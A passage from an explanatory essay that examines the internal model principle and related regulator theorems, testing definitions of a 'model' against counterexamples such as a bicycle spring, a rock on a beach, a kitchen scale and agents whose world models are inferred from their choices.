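The principle can also require distinctions that the 1970 theorem lets a regulator ignore. Suppose the pushes come left, left, right, over and over. A regulator that sees each push as it comes can treat the two left pushes alike, because the same action cancels both. A controller that receives no outside signal while it succeeds must tell them apart, because the first is followed by another left push and the second by a right one, so it needs at least three states.

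### How much the assumptions contain

If two exosystem states corresponded to the same controller state, the controller, running on its own, would go through the same sequence in both cases, and nobody could tell the cases apart by watching it. Detectability rules this out, so f is injective. Without detectability, the controller could merge states. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle* gives the example of a robot that walks right along numbered squares while a controller alternates between "even" and "odd". The controller's changes match the robot's, but they don't show that the robot is moving ever further away.

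Harwood also wrote an explanation of this principle, *The Internal Model Principle*, which has the same title as Baez's post. A reader commented that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. Harwood largely agreed, and added that the interesting claim is that real controllers satisfy the assumptions when they work. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle* shows that in the simplest version of the theorem, error feedback and detectability together are equivalent to an injective mapping.

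How serious this is depends on why detectability holds. In the left-left-right task, success requires it. The three possible starting points call for three different sequences of responses, so the starting point can eventually be inferred from the states of any successful controller. But detectability can also hold for reasons unrelated to success, and both of Thobani's counterexamples rely on this.

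Wonham mentions that one could drop the assumption by replacing the exosystem with its "observable factor", which merges any states that the controller never distinguishes. The putter would then qualify again, because all the positions of the hole would merge into one state, and a putter fixed at 63 degrees would be a perfect copy of that one-state world.

### The bicycle spring

Thobani's first counterexample is a bicycle with front suspension. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, and its state is the pair (H, ΔH), the current height and the change in height by the next step. The controller is the spring, whose state is its length and the change in its length. The plant is the frame. Regulation succeeds when the frame's displacement isn't changing, which by stipulation happens exactly when the ground is level. The ground obeys a halving rule:

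H(t+1) = H(t) + ΔH(t)

ΔH(t+1) = ΔH(t)/2 if |ΔH(t)| ≥ 0.1, and 0 otherwise.

If the height starts at 0 and the first rise is 0.8, the next heights are 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.55, and the ground is level from then on.

Thobani assumes that each ground height puts a different force on the spring and so gives it a different length. The spring's state therefore reveals the ground's state, which determines the next state of the ground and hence of the spring. This means that the spring's current state determines its next one, and that the spring is an injective image of the ground. Yet the spring isn't a model of the ground in any ordinary sense. It carries information about the ground only while the ground is pressing on it, and a rider can't lift the wheel and use the spring to predict what the road will do next.

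However, the spring in this example doesn't regulate anything. The frame is steady exactly when the ground is level, and the halving rule makes the ground level. A rigid rod would do just as well by this standard, although its length would never change and so would carry no information about the ground. A real suspension is useful on the bumps, where it makes the frame move less than the wheel, but Thobani counts every such moment as a failure. The physics is also doubtful, because a spring on level ground carries the same weight at any altitude and so would return to the same length on every plateau.

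The bicycle also fails Wonham's assumptions as stated. It meets Thobani's paraphrase of perfect regulation, which is staying in the good states "at least asymptotically". But *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II* gives the full condition, which requires every state of the exosystem, together with the corresponding controller and plant states, to be good. The bicycle fails this condition because the exosystem includes a state with a height of 0 and a rise of 0.8, in which the frame is moving.

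A kitchen scale repairs the example, because it has no slopes and so avoids the doubtful physics. Let the exosystem be a bag of flour with one of finitely many weights, let the controller be the needle, and let success mean that the needle points to the correct mark. The needle moves until it reaches that mark and then stays there. All four assumptions hold. The exosystem and the settled needle both follow the rule "no change", and each weight has its own mark. The stricter definition therefore excludes the putter but still admits something much like the shopkeeper's order form.

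Engineers still have good reason to care about this dull case. Wonham's example of an internal model is the integrator, a component that adds up past errors and holds the total once the error is zero. A car's cruise control can use one to store the throttle setting that a steady slope requires, and this single number is its whole "model" of the slope. Error feedback alone can reduce the final error but not eliminate it, and only by reacting very strongly to small deviations. Adding the integrator brings the error to exactly zero, even if the car's weight or engine differs somewhat from what the designer expected.

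### Calculating and causing

The spring and the scale pass the test of running on their own because the formal version of error feedback requires only that the controller's next state can be calculated from its current one. The outside world may still affect the controller. In the pointer example, a controller that measured every push and then set itself to the opposite direction would also pass. Whenever it succeeds, its setting corresponds to the push, so the setting is enough to calculate what comes next.

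Thobani considers a stricter version, in which the exosystem must have no causal effect on the controller during perfect regulation. This would exclude the spring and the scale. Anyone who cites the principle as evidence about brains would also have to show that a brain's surroundings have no causal effect on it while it is regulating perfectly. Thobani's second counterexample is meant to refute even this stricter version.

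### The rock and the waves

Waves arrive at a beach one per time step, alternately high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws a rock far up the beach, out of reach of all later waves. If it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed, where the rock stays. The rock also contains a clock, perhaps in the pattern of its radioactive emissions, which is never in the same state twice. The rock's full state is the pair of its clock's state and its location.

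The clock indicates how many steps have passed, and the location indicates what the first wave was. Since the waves alternate, the two together determine the height of the current wave.

| Steps since the first wave | Rock on the beach | Rock on the seabed |
|---|---|---|
| even number | high wave | low wave |
| odd number | low wave | high wave |

Thobani now groups the rock's states by the wave height they accompany. The "high" group contains the states at even times on the beach and odd times on the seabed, and the "low" group contains the rest. Each wave height has its own group, and the rock switches groups at each step, just as the waves alternate. By the principle's definition, the rock therefore contains a model of the waves, although no wave affects it after the first. The same construction works for any exosystem with a fixed rule and any object that has a clock and keeps a lasting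 trace of the exosystem's starting state.

The grouping follows a construction in Chalmers (1996), *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, a reply to Putnam's triviality argument about computation. Chalmers objected that Putnam's system merely happens to go through the right sequence once. To run a program, he argued, an object must satisfy a set of conditionals. For every state, including those it never enters, if the object were in that state, however it got there, it would move to the correct next state.

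Chalmers then showed that an object needs only a clock and a *dial* to satisfy these conditionals as well. The clock must keep going whatever happens around it, and the dial can be any part that stays where it is set, such as a mark on a rock. For example, a program might have two separate loops, in which A alternates with B and C alternates with D. When the dial is at 1, odd clock readings count as A and even ones as B. When it is at 2, they count as C and D. From any combination of clock reading and dial position, the object moves to one that counts as the program's next state. In Thobani's example, the first wave sets the dial.

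The construction, which Chalmers didn't take to show that rocks have minds, works because a program that takes no input has hardly any structure. From each starting point, it can only follow one fixed path until it begins to repeat itself. Wonham's exosystem is a program of this kind, with a finite set of states, one successor for each and no input. A definition that only requires the controller to mirror such an exosystem therefore requires no more than a clock and a dial can supply.

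### Could someone read the rock?

Thobani argues that nobody could use the rock to forecast the waves, which is a natural test of whether the rock is a model. The clock has infinitely many states, so each group is an infinitely long list that no one could store. Without some real similarity among the members of a group, there is no other way to recognize them.

This argument fails for the alternating waves. Harwood retells the story in *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* with a clock that registers only whether an even or odd number of hours has passed. The wave is high if the rock is on the beach at an even hour or on the seabed at an odd one, so one short rule, the XOR of two bits, decodes the rock. Someone with a radiation counter who knew how radioactive the rock was at the start could work out the hour and apply the rule. More complicated exosystems don't need an infinite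 list either, as long as a computer can follow their rule, because a finite program can run the rule forward from the starting state to the given time.

But such a program contains the exosystem's rule, which is a better reason than the infinite list to deny that the rock is a model. The rock supplies only the time and the starting point, so the reader has to know already that the waves alternate. If every wave were the same height as the first, the same rock would work equally well, and the reader would ignore the clock. By contrast, if the pushes on the pointer stopped alternating, a controller that switched after each success would no longer work, and an engineer would have to rebuild it.

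### Disturbing the examples

Schweizer lists a dozen authors who have answered triviality arguments about computation by restricting which mappings count. The two main restrictions are that the mapping must still hold when circumstances change, and that the states must not be defined just to make it hold.

To apply the first, imagine that a swimmer carries the rock from the beach to the seabed. Its groups keep alternating, so Chalmers's conditionals still hold, but the groups no longer alternate in time with the waves. Harwood makes a similar point with two unconnected clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Each mirrors the other while both keep time, but smashing the Brighton clock has no effect on the Aberystwyth clock. Harwood says that these clocks meet the principle's conditions, and complains that the principle leaves open what a controller does when something nudges it out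 of the good states.

That criticism is fair for the version Harwood discusses, which assumes that the joint system is already in the good states and never leaves them. It doesn't apply to Wonham's 2018 version, where internal stability requires *every* starting state to lead to the good ones. Clocks that start three hours apart stay three hours apart, so they don't meet this requirement. The rock doesn't either, because two wave heights and two groups make four joint states, and the two mismatched ones lead only to each other. Thobani's paraphrase of internal stability leaves out this requirement and requires only that the exosystem's state determine the others. For the rock, Thobani checks only the definition of a model, since the story has no plant and no target.

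| Device | Keeps pace without a signal from outside | Gets back in step after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| bicycle spring | no | yes |
| rock | yes | no |
| two unconnected clocks | yes | no |
| pointer controller | yes | yes |

A definition that required both properties would exclude the spring, the rock and the clocks, and keep the controller that cancels the pushes. But the existing definition doesn't require the ability to recover, so anyone who relies on recovery to exclude the rock has to add it to the meaning of "model". The proof doesn't need recovery either, since the derivation in *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II* uses only the facts that the final states are good and that the system stays among them.

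In the debate about computation, Bishop responded to the demand for robustness in 2002 with a weaker claim, that over a finite period every open system goes through the steps a given program takes on a given input, even if it would have behaved wrongly on any other input. The equivalent for regulation is a tape recording of the pointer controller's settings. If someone starts the tape at the right moment, it cancels every push until it runs out. The tape does regulate on that occasion, but it doesn't threaten Wonham's theorem, which concerns all starting states and not a single run.

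### Restricting the states

The other restriction, which allows only natural states, is harder to define. Chalmers doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and thinks one is needed if having a mind is to be an objective matter. That line matters less for regulators. An engineer could insist on fixing the controller's states before looking at the exosystem, much as Curtis-Trudel relies on context to fix how we describe a computer. Wonham's theorem takes the controller's states as given. Without grouping, the rock fails, because its clock never repeats and so no single state of the rock corresponds to a high wave. But fixing the states first rules out only groupings that someone defines by consulting the waves. The grouping "on the beach at an even hour or on the seabed at an odd one" doesn't mention waves, so it is still allowed.

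Chalmers's own solution requires the program's state to consist of several components, each corresponding to a separate region of the object, and the regions to affect one another as the components do. An object could fake this structure only if every region contained a record of all the others. With three components, the records would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Chalmers concedes that such giant fakes remain logically possible, and that requiring separate regions may be too strict for computers that move data around in memory.

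For regulators, this would mean that an autopilot with a model of the sea needs separate parts for the wind and the swell, with the wind part affecting the swell part. That is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model, but Wonham's theorem doesn't provide it, because a state in the theorem has no parts. The stricter definition also doesn't help with the rock, since waves that are only high or low have no parts to match.

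### What the stricter definition still admits

The kitchen scale is therefore the hardest counterexample to exclude. It satisfies Wonham's assumptions exactly and recovers from disturbances, and its states do not need regrouping. Forbidding any causal influence during success would exclude it, but the integrator passes that test and also stores only a number. When the signal is constant, the principle requires only that the controller hold a value.

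Harwood also objects that the controller needn't affect anything. Wonham compares the exosystem to an orchestra, and the controller and plant to an "attentive but passive audience". In the example in *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II*, a target moves around a ring of squares, and an agent stays put until the target lands on its square, then moves along with it. On a ring of ten squares the agent waits at most nine steps, and it never influences the target. This objection is weaker than the one about the scale, though. Someone in the audience who taps along with the orchestra, and can find the beat again after losing it, plausibly does have a model of the beat. A self-correcting copy of the exosystem also looks less trivial when the exosystem is richer.

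This richer conclusion comes from a much narrower theorem. Everything in it is deterministic, and Harwood points out that if the waves were at all irregular, no controller running on its own could stay in step with them. Many real controllers never reach zero error and keep making small corrections. Wonham quotes Mark Twain, whose teacher on a Mississippi steamboat told him to "steer by the shape that's in your head" and ignore the one before his eyes, but most pilots keep looking at the river. A brain, too, usually works with partial information that keeps arriving, so the internal model principle describes it no better than the 1970 theorem does.

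## What a theorem about real models has to add

A fixed putter, an order form and a bicycle spring each satisfy some published definition of a model, but people object that the putter carries no information, the order form is only a copy, and the spring tracks the ground only while the ground is pressing on it. These objections rest on different ideas of what a model should do: keep information after its source has gone, change with evidence as beliefs do, help an agent to act, or keep working without live input. Researchers have proved theorems about the first two requirements, but the last two are harder to derive from good performance.

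### Storing information for an unknown task

In Wentworth's first repair, the regulator receives an input X and acts on it immediately. A later theorem in the same post splits the input into two stages. The regulator receives X, stores something about it in a memory M, and loses access to X. It then receives Y, which determines the task but carries no information about the system's state S. It must use only M and Y to choose an action that maximizes expected utility.

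Suppose two observations lead to different posteriors for S, and that the best actions after them differ in at least one possible task. A regulator that stored the same M after both would act the same way in that task and get one of them wrong. If there is such a task for every pair of different posteriors, an optimal regulator must store something different for each posterior. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the best action is the same in every task, so storing different things would waste memory. The smallest M that allows optimal play therefore has exactly one value for each posterior. Wentworth calls M isomorphic to the posterior, which is correct here because each can be worked out from the other.

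For example, let S be 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and let X simply be S.

| S | Is S at most 2? | Is S odd? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no |

If the regulator only has to answer "Is S at most 2?", it can store 1 bit without recording whether S was 1 or 2. If it might also have to answer "Is S odd?", all four rows differ, so it has to store 2 bits, which identify S exactly.

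The argument against forgetting is the same as the argument for forced distinctions, applied to memory instead of action. It covers every optimal regulator, including those that store more than they need, as long as no two actions tie for best. The condition that M be as small as possible is needed only to show that M contains nothing more than the regulator needs.

When X leaves S uncertain, the range of tasks has to be wider. In the earlier case of two sensors reading a fair bit S, the probability that S is 1 could be about 94%, 50% or 6%. In each of two possible tasks, the regulator can buy a ticket that pays £1 if S is 1. The ticket costs 70p in one task and 30p in the other. The regulator should buy at both prices when the probability is 94%, only at 30p when it is 50%, and at neither price when it is 6%, so M needs three values.

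Copying the first sensor is no longer optimal. If the ticket costs 70p, a regulator that remembers only the first reading gains an average of 5p a round, while one that combines the two readings gains 8p. So a wider range of tasks forces the regulator to combine its evidence. But if other observations could lead to probabilities of 93% and 94%, the regulator would have to tell them apart only if a ticket were priced between 93p and 94p.

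### Is it a corollary, and does a copy pass?

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, the student's post, calls the result a corollary of the *minimal map theorem*, which says that the smallest summary of X that keeps all of X's information about S is the posterior. Statisticians call this kind of summary a minimal sufficient statistic. The student is right about the last step of the proof, where Wentworth openly relies on the minimal map theorem. But that theorem assumes the summary must keep all the information about S. Wentworth adds a reason for a regulator to keep it all, because the regulator doesn't yet know what it will have to do.

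The post also makes the more useful point that a regulator needs to predict only the utility of its options to maximize utility, so it may not need a model of the rest of its environment. For example, the regulator that has to answer only the question "Is S at most 2?" can throw away half the information. Wentworth's theorem is consistent with this, because the amount of detail a regulator must store depends on its range of tasks, and a regulator with one narrow task may need hardly any.

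A more serious objection is that a stored copy of S still meets the theorem's condition. In the four-value example, M can simply be a written record of the number. A shopkeeper also meets the condition by noting the day's sales on a pad before learning whether the next job is to reorder stock or to report the takings. The theorem excludes a constant M whenever the tasks make the state matter, but it can't exclude a copy when the regulator is given the state directly. In the two-sensor example, the regulator isn't given the answer and has to combine the evidence. Keeping the right information can therefore take work, but it is only part of what people expect of a model.

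### Agents that make mistakes

Wentworth's theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally. Yamin, Deka and colleagues prove a similar result for nearly optimal agents in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026). Their agent isn't told which of several environments it is in. Suppose a delivery robot reaches identical-looking junctions in two buildings, and the correct door is on the left in one building and on the right in the other. The robot can't tell which door to take by looking at the junction, so to succeed in both buildings, its memory must differ between them. If it takes the wrong door at most one time in ten in each building, the probability distributions of its memory states in the two buildings must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

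The robot needs only one bit to remember which building it is in, and one bit is far from a model of the building. Yamin and colleagues accept this. They further assume that an agent's memory is good enough to estimate how well each action would serve a rich set of additional goals, and they prove that one can then decode from the memory what each action would lead to next.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average. The tasks are bets on what will happen after a given series of actions. Suppose an agent's memory is the same after two equally common histories, but some event is 80% likely after one and 20% after the other. Whatever rule the agent follows, it will win half of its even-money bets on whether the event happens, whereas an agent that could tell the histories apart would win 80%. An agent that wins clearly more than half must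 therefore remember something that distinguishes the histories.

Nayebi also explains how a constant policy can pass the tests. If the event almost always happens, an agent that always bets on it does very well without distinguishing anything, so the tests must include enough cases where it happens and enough where it doesn't. With such tests, even-money bets still show only whether the agent treats an event as more or less likely than not. Recovering the probability itself requires bets at many different odds, like the 70p and 30p tickets. Nayebi concludes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test.

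### Reading a model from an agent's choices

One can also look for a model in what an agent does, without considering its memory. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a set of estimates, with a known limit on their error, of how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other state. These estimates describe the effects of actions, which the mapping h in the 1970 theorem leaves out.

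Their agent can observe its environment fully and accepts many different goals, each consisting of up to n steps. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that someone who can watch how the agent responds to different goals can work out each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

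If P is one-half and δ is 10%, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501 steps.

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. The agent has to push it 100 times and commit in advance to opening it either at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. By varying k, an observer can find the point where the agent switches, which is close to 70. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. Even so, the probabilities recovered this way became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

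An agent that always does the same thing can't meet this standard, because different goals require different choices. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with the 1970 theorem on this point. They also prove that an agent's choices can be optimal for goals that concern only the next step and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The hunter and the golfer each act once for a single purpose, which gives an observer even less evidence.

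*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes two assumptions of the original proof by extending the result to agents that randomize and agents that can't observe everything. It also shows that less general agents already contain enough information for a model. But Richens and colleagues note that such a proof shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model someone else can extract. The agent need not use that model to plan.

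### Counting the bits in a policy

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows how much of the environment is encoded in the optimal policy of an agent with a single goal. The environment has n states, and the agent has m actions in each. Before learning anything about the environment, an observer treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. The paper proves that learning which policy is optimal then gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

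With three states and three actions there are 27 policies, the same as the number of mappings in the three-state table. Swapping the labels of the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to one twenty-seventh of them, which gives log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits of information.

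The figure is the same for all 27 policies, including the three that take the same action in every state. If "always take r1" is optimal, knowing this gives 4.75 bits of information about how the environment works, even though the agent's actions reveal nothing about the environment's current state. Only someone who already knows that the policy is optimal has this information. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of any model inside the agent, and their count would be the same for a thoughtful agent and a fixed putter in a world where fixing the putter was best.

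Ruffini measures shared information by program length instead. Let K(W) be the length of the shortest program that describes the world W, and K(W|R) the length of the shortest program that does so when given the regulator R as input. The regulator contains a model of the world if K(W|R) is smaller than K(W). The difference, written M(W:R), is the amount of structure the two share. By this definition, even an on/off thermostat with no working replica of the room contains a model, because its design reflects the fact that heating warms a room.

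A regulator is good, in Ruffini's sense, if it makes the record of outcomes easier to compress. Let Δ be the number of bits by which switching the regulator on shortens that record. For any particular world and regulator that could have produced a record x, Ruffini proves that

P(W, R | x) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant. Each bit by which the shared information falls short of Δ therefore halves the limit on that pair's probability. Ruffini concludes that a successful regulator is very unlikely to share little information with its world.

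The conclusion doesn't follow, because the limit applies to one pair at a time. Suppose, as a variant of the fixed putter example, that a loudspeaker plays a fixed sequence of 100 random bits unless muted, and the regulator holds down its mute button. The record changes from noise to silence, so Δ is about 100, yet the regulator shares almost no information with the noise. The formula gives each such loudspeaker a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but there is one for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so their combined probability can be quite high.

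### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues ask whether someone could consistently interpret the regulator's changing internal state as a belief. Unlike the 1970 theorem, theirs applies to thermostats. One example is the earlier thermostat, with its thresholds of 19°C and 21°C, in a room that warms by a degree per time step when the heating is on and cools by a degree when it is off.

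| Heating now | Temperature now | Temperature next | Heating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19°C | 20°C | on |
| on | 20°C | 21°C | off |
| off | 21°C | 20°C | off |
| off | 20°C | 19°C | on |

These four combinations lead only to one another, and the temperature is acceptable in all of them. Virgo and colleagues call such a collection a *regulating set* and count anything that has one as a good regulator.

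An observer can now interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20°C or 21°C. Someone who held the first belief and then heated the room for one step would expect 20°C or 21°C. If the sensor then read 21°C, they should conclude that the room is at 21°C, which fits the belief for "off", and the thermostat switches off. If the sensor read 20°C, they should conclude that the room is at 20°C, which fits the belief for "on", and the thermostat stays on. The belief for "on" is less precise than the evidence allows, since it still includes 19°C, but the definition permits forgetting.

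According to the theorem, something is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret its states as beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is being met. For each state of the regulator, the observer finds the beliefs by listing the states of the surroundings that accompany it in the regulating set. These beliefs update consistently because a system that starts in the set stays in it.

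This result covers every good regulator, with no condition on simplicity and no need for the regulator to see the system's state. It also applies to an organism that regulates its own temperature, though the beliefs are still about its surroundings. However, the proof does little more than translate between two descriptions of the same behaviour, so it gives no evidence about mechanism beyond the fact that regulation succeeds. The observer also has to choose the boundary between the regulator and its surroundings, the regulator's goal and the regulating set, and different choices can lead to different beliefs. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, but they hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

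Virgo and colleagues distinguish the detective from the doorstop by describing the detective as highly "intertwined" with the environment, and they leave a fuller account of that idea for later work. Counting beliefs would not be enough, because a kitchen scale with a thousand marks has a thousand beliefs to the thermostat's two, yet each is determined directly by the bag on the scale.

### Using a model

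Thobani proposes that a model must do more than allow an interpretation. Its variables must serve as predictions about the system, and an agent, either the regulator itself or a person, must be able to use those predictions to succeed at something. Whether something is a model then depends partly on who is using it. A fuel gauge represents the fuel in the tank for a driver who uses it to decide when to stop, but not for a moth that lands on the dial.

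Enactivists reject this proposal. They explain cognition through an organism's activity in its surroundings and try to do without inner representations. Thobani cites Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2020), who interpret the 1970 theorem to mean that the model is in the regulator's dynamics, including its actions. On that view, an animal's way of life can be a model of its environment without anything inside the animal representing the environment.

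Thobani has two replies. The first is that if representation isn't required, enactivists need some other way to exclude trivial cases. The second is that many scientists want internal models in their theories because a model would let an organism consider an action without performing it, which is hard to explain if the model consists of the organism's actions. The second reply will persuade only those who already think that organisms do this, but the first raises a problem for everyone. Virgo and colleagues' approach is close in spirit to enactivism, because their models arise from the coupling between a regulator and its surroundings, but Virgo and colleagues accept trivial cases instead of excluding them.

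An experimenter can test for use by changing the supposed model and seeing whether behaviour changes with it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, build this test into a definition for neural networks. Let α(w) be the input that the network receives when the world is in state w, and f(α(w)) the internal state that results. The network contains a world model if

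g(f(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ picks out some feature of the world and g reads the same feature from the internal state. Both functions have to be simple, because a sufficiently complicated g could do all the modelling itself.

One example is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single unit in it turned out to track whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive text when researchers fixed that unit at one value and negative text when they fixed it at another, so the unit had a causal effect on the output.

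Li and colleagues add two conditions to exclude trivial models. A model is *learned* only if no comparably simple function could read the same feature directly from the input, and *emergent* only if none could read it from the output. A copied state fails the first condition, because the feature was already in the input. The shopkeeper's order form fails both. If "simple" means linear, the XOR regulator from the earlier example meets the first condition, because no linear function of its input bits provides the feature it extracts. But its output gives that feature directly, so the model isn't emergent.

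This definition and the one that Richens and colleagues use can give opposite results. Li and colleagues imagine a program that plays noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences and always predicts the next position correctly. They don't think it helpful to say that this program has a model of the game. Richens and colleagues would say that an agent has a model if its choices were good enough, whatever was inside it. Both definitions are legitimate, but only the one by Li and colleagues bears on what a neurologist or an engineer would find by looking inside an agent.

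### Running without live input

Li and colleagues require a network to represent the current state of the world, but not to simulate what would happen next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires an internal simulator that can predict the effects of actions. It traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described a surrogate for reality that a mind could run before events happen. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous", since people apply it to video generators, simulators and several kinds of predictors.

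Thobani calls offline running *decouplability* and treats it as a possible further requirement. Decouplability is separate from use. A driver uses a fuel gauge, but it is no help once disconnected from the tank. The rock on the beach keeps pace with the waves without further input, but nobody uses it. Thobani considers complete decoupling too strict and suggests that weaker degrees may be enough. A navigator in fog can estimate a ship's position from its speed and heading, but the errors grow until the next landmark appears. One could measure the degree of decoupling by how long the predictions remain useful.

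A model that predicts well in normal operation may still fail to predict what a different action would do. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) separate models of how an environment responds to any actions from models of what happens when a particular agent acts in it. In their example, an agent can either reset a hidden bit at random or leave it alone, and it gets a noisy reading of the bit after each action. If the readings are right 80% of the time and keep agreeing while the agent leaves the bit alone, the probability of the more likely value rises from 80% to 94%, then 98.5%, and so on without end. A complete model of the environment therefore needs infinitely many states.

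But suppose the agent never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row. It then gets at most three readings before the next reset, and only seven different probabilities can occur. A model with finitely many states can predict everything that happens while this agent acts, but it makes no prediction about a fourth reading. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact representation found in an agent may describe the agent's own routine rather than the environment in general.

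A theorem could make offline running necessary by setting a task that cuts off the regulator's input. If two different last sightings of land require a ship to steer different courses after half an hour in fog, the sightings must leave different traces on board, by the same argument that Wentworth uses for memory. The internal model principle gives a similar result for signals that follow a fixed rule, since its controller receives no error signal while it succeeds.

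Behaviour alone still can't show that the navigator simulates anything, because the navigator could look up each course in a book that covers every possible sighting and every sequence of headings since. If the ship chose among eight headings every ten minutes, there would be 8⁶ = 262,144 possible sequences after an hour. With a thousand distinguishable sightings, the book would need 262 million entries. A theorem that assumed limited storage could rule out the book. To show that the navigator must simulate the voyage, it would also have to rule out every other method that fits in that storage without simulating, and none of these results addresses that.

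### Five cases compared

The judgments below assume that each device succeeds at its task, because the theorem about beliefs applies only to good regulators. The judgments about retained information also assume a range of later tasks in which the system's state matters. The copied state, a number such as the day's sales, only partly meets Thobani's requirement, because the shopkeeper can use it to decide what to order but not to predict anything they haven't already seen. The detective can work out at home, without new evidence, where a suspect is likely to go next.

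| Case | Retained information | Belief updating | Use by an agent | Running without live input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant action | no | yes, but the belief never changes | no | no |
| Copied state | yes, if stored until the task is known | yes, but each belief only repeats the latest input | partly | no, it only keeps an old value |
| Suspension spring | no, the ground has to keep pressing on it | yes, about the current height of the ground | no | no |
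| Doorstop | no | yes, but the belief never changes | no | no |
| Detective | yes | yes, with every clue | yes | yes, for a time |
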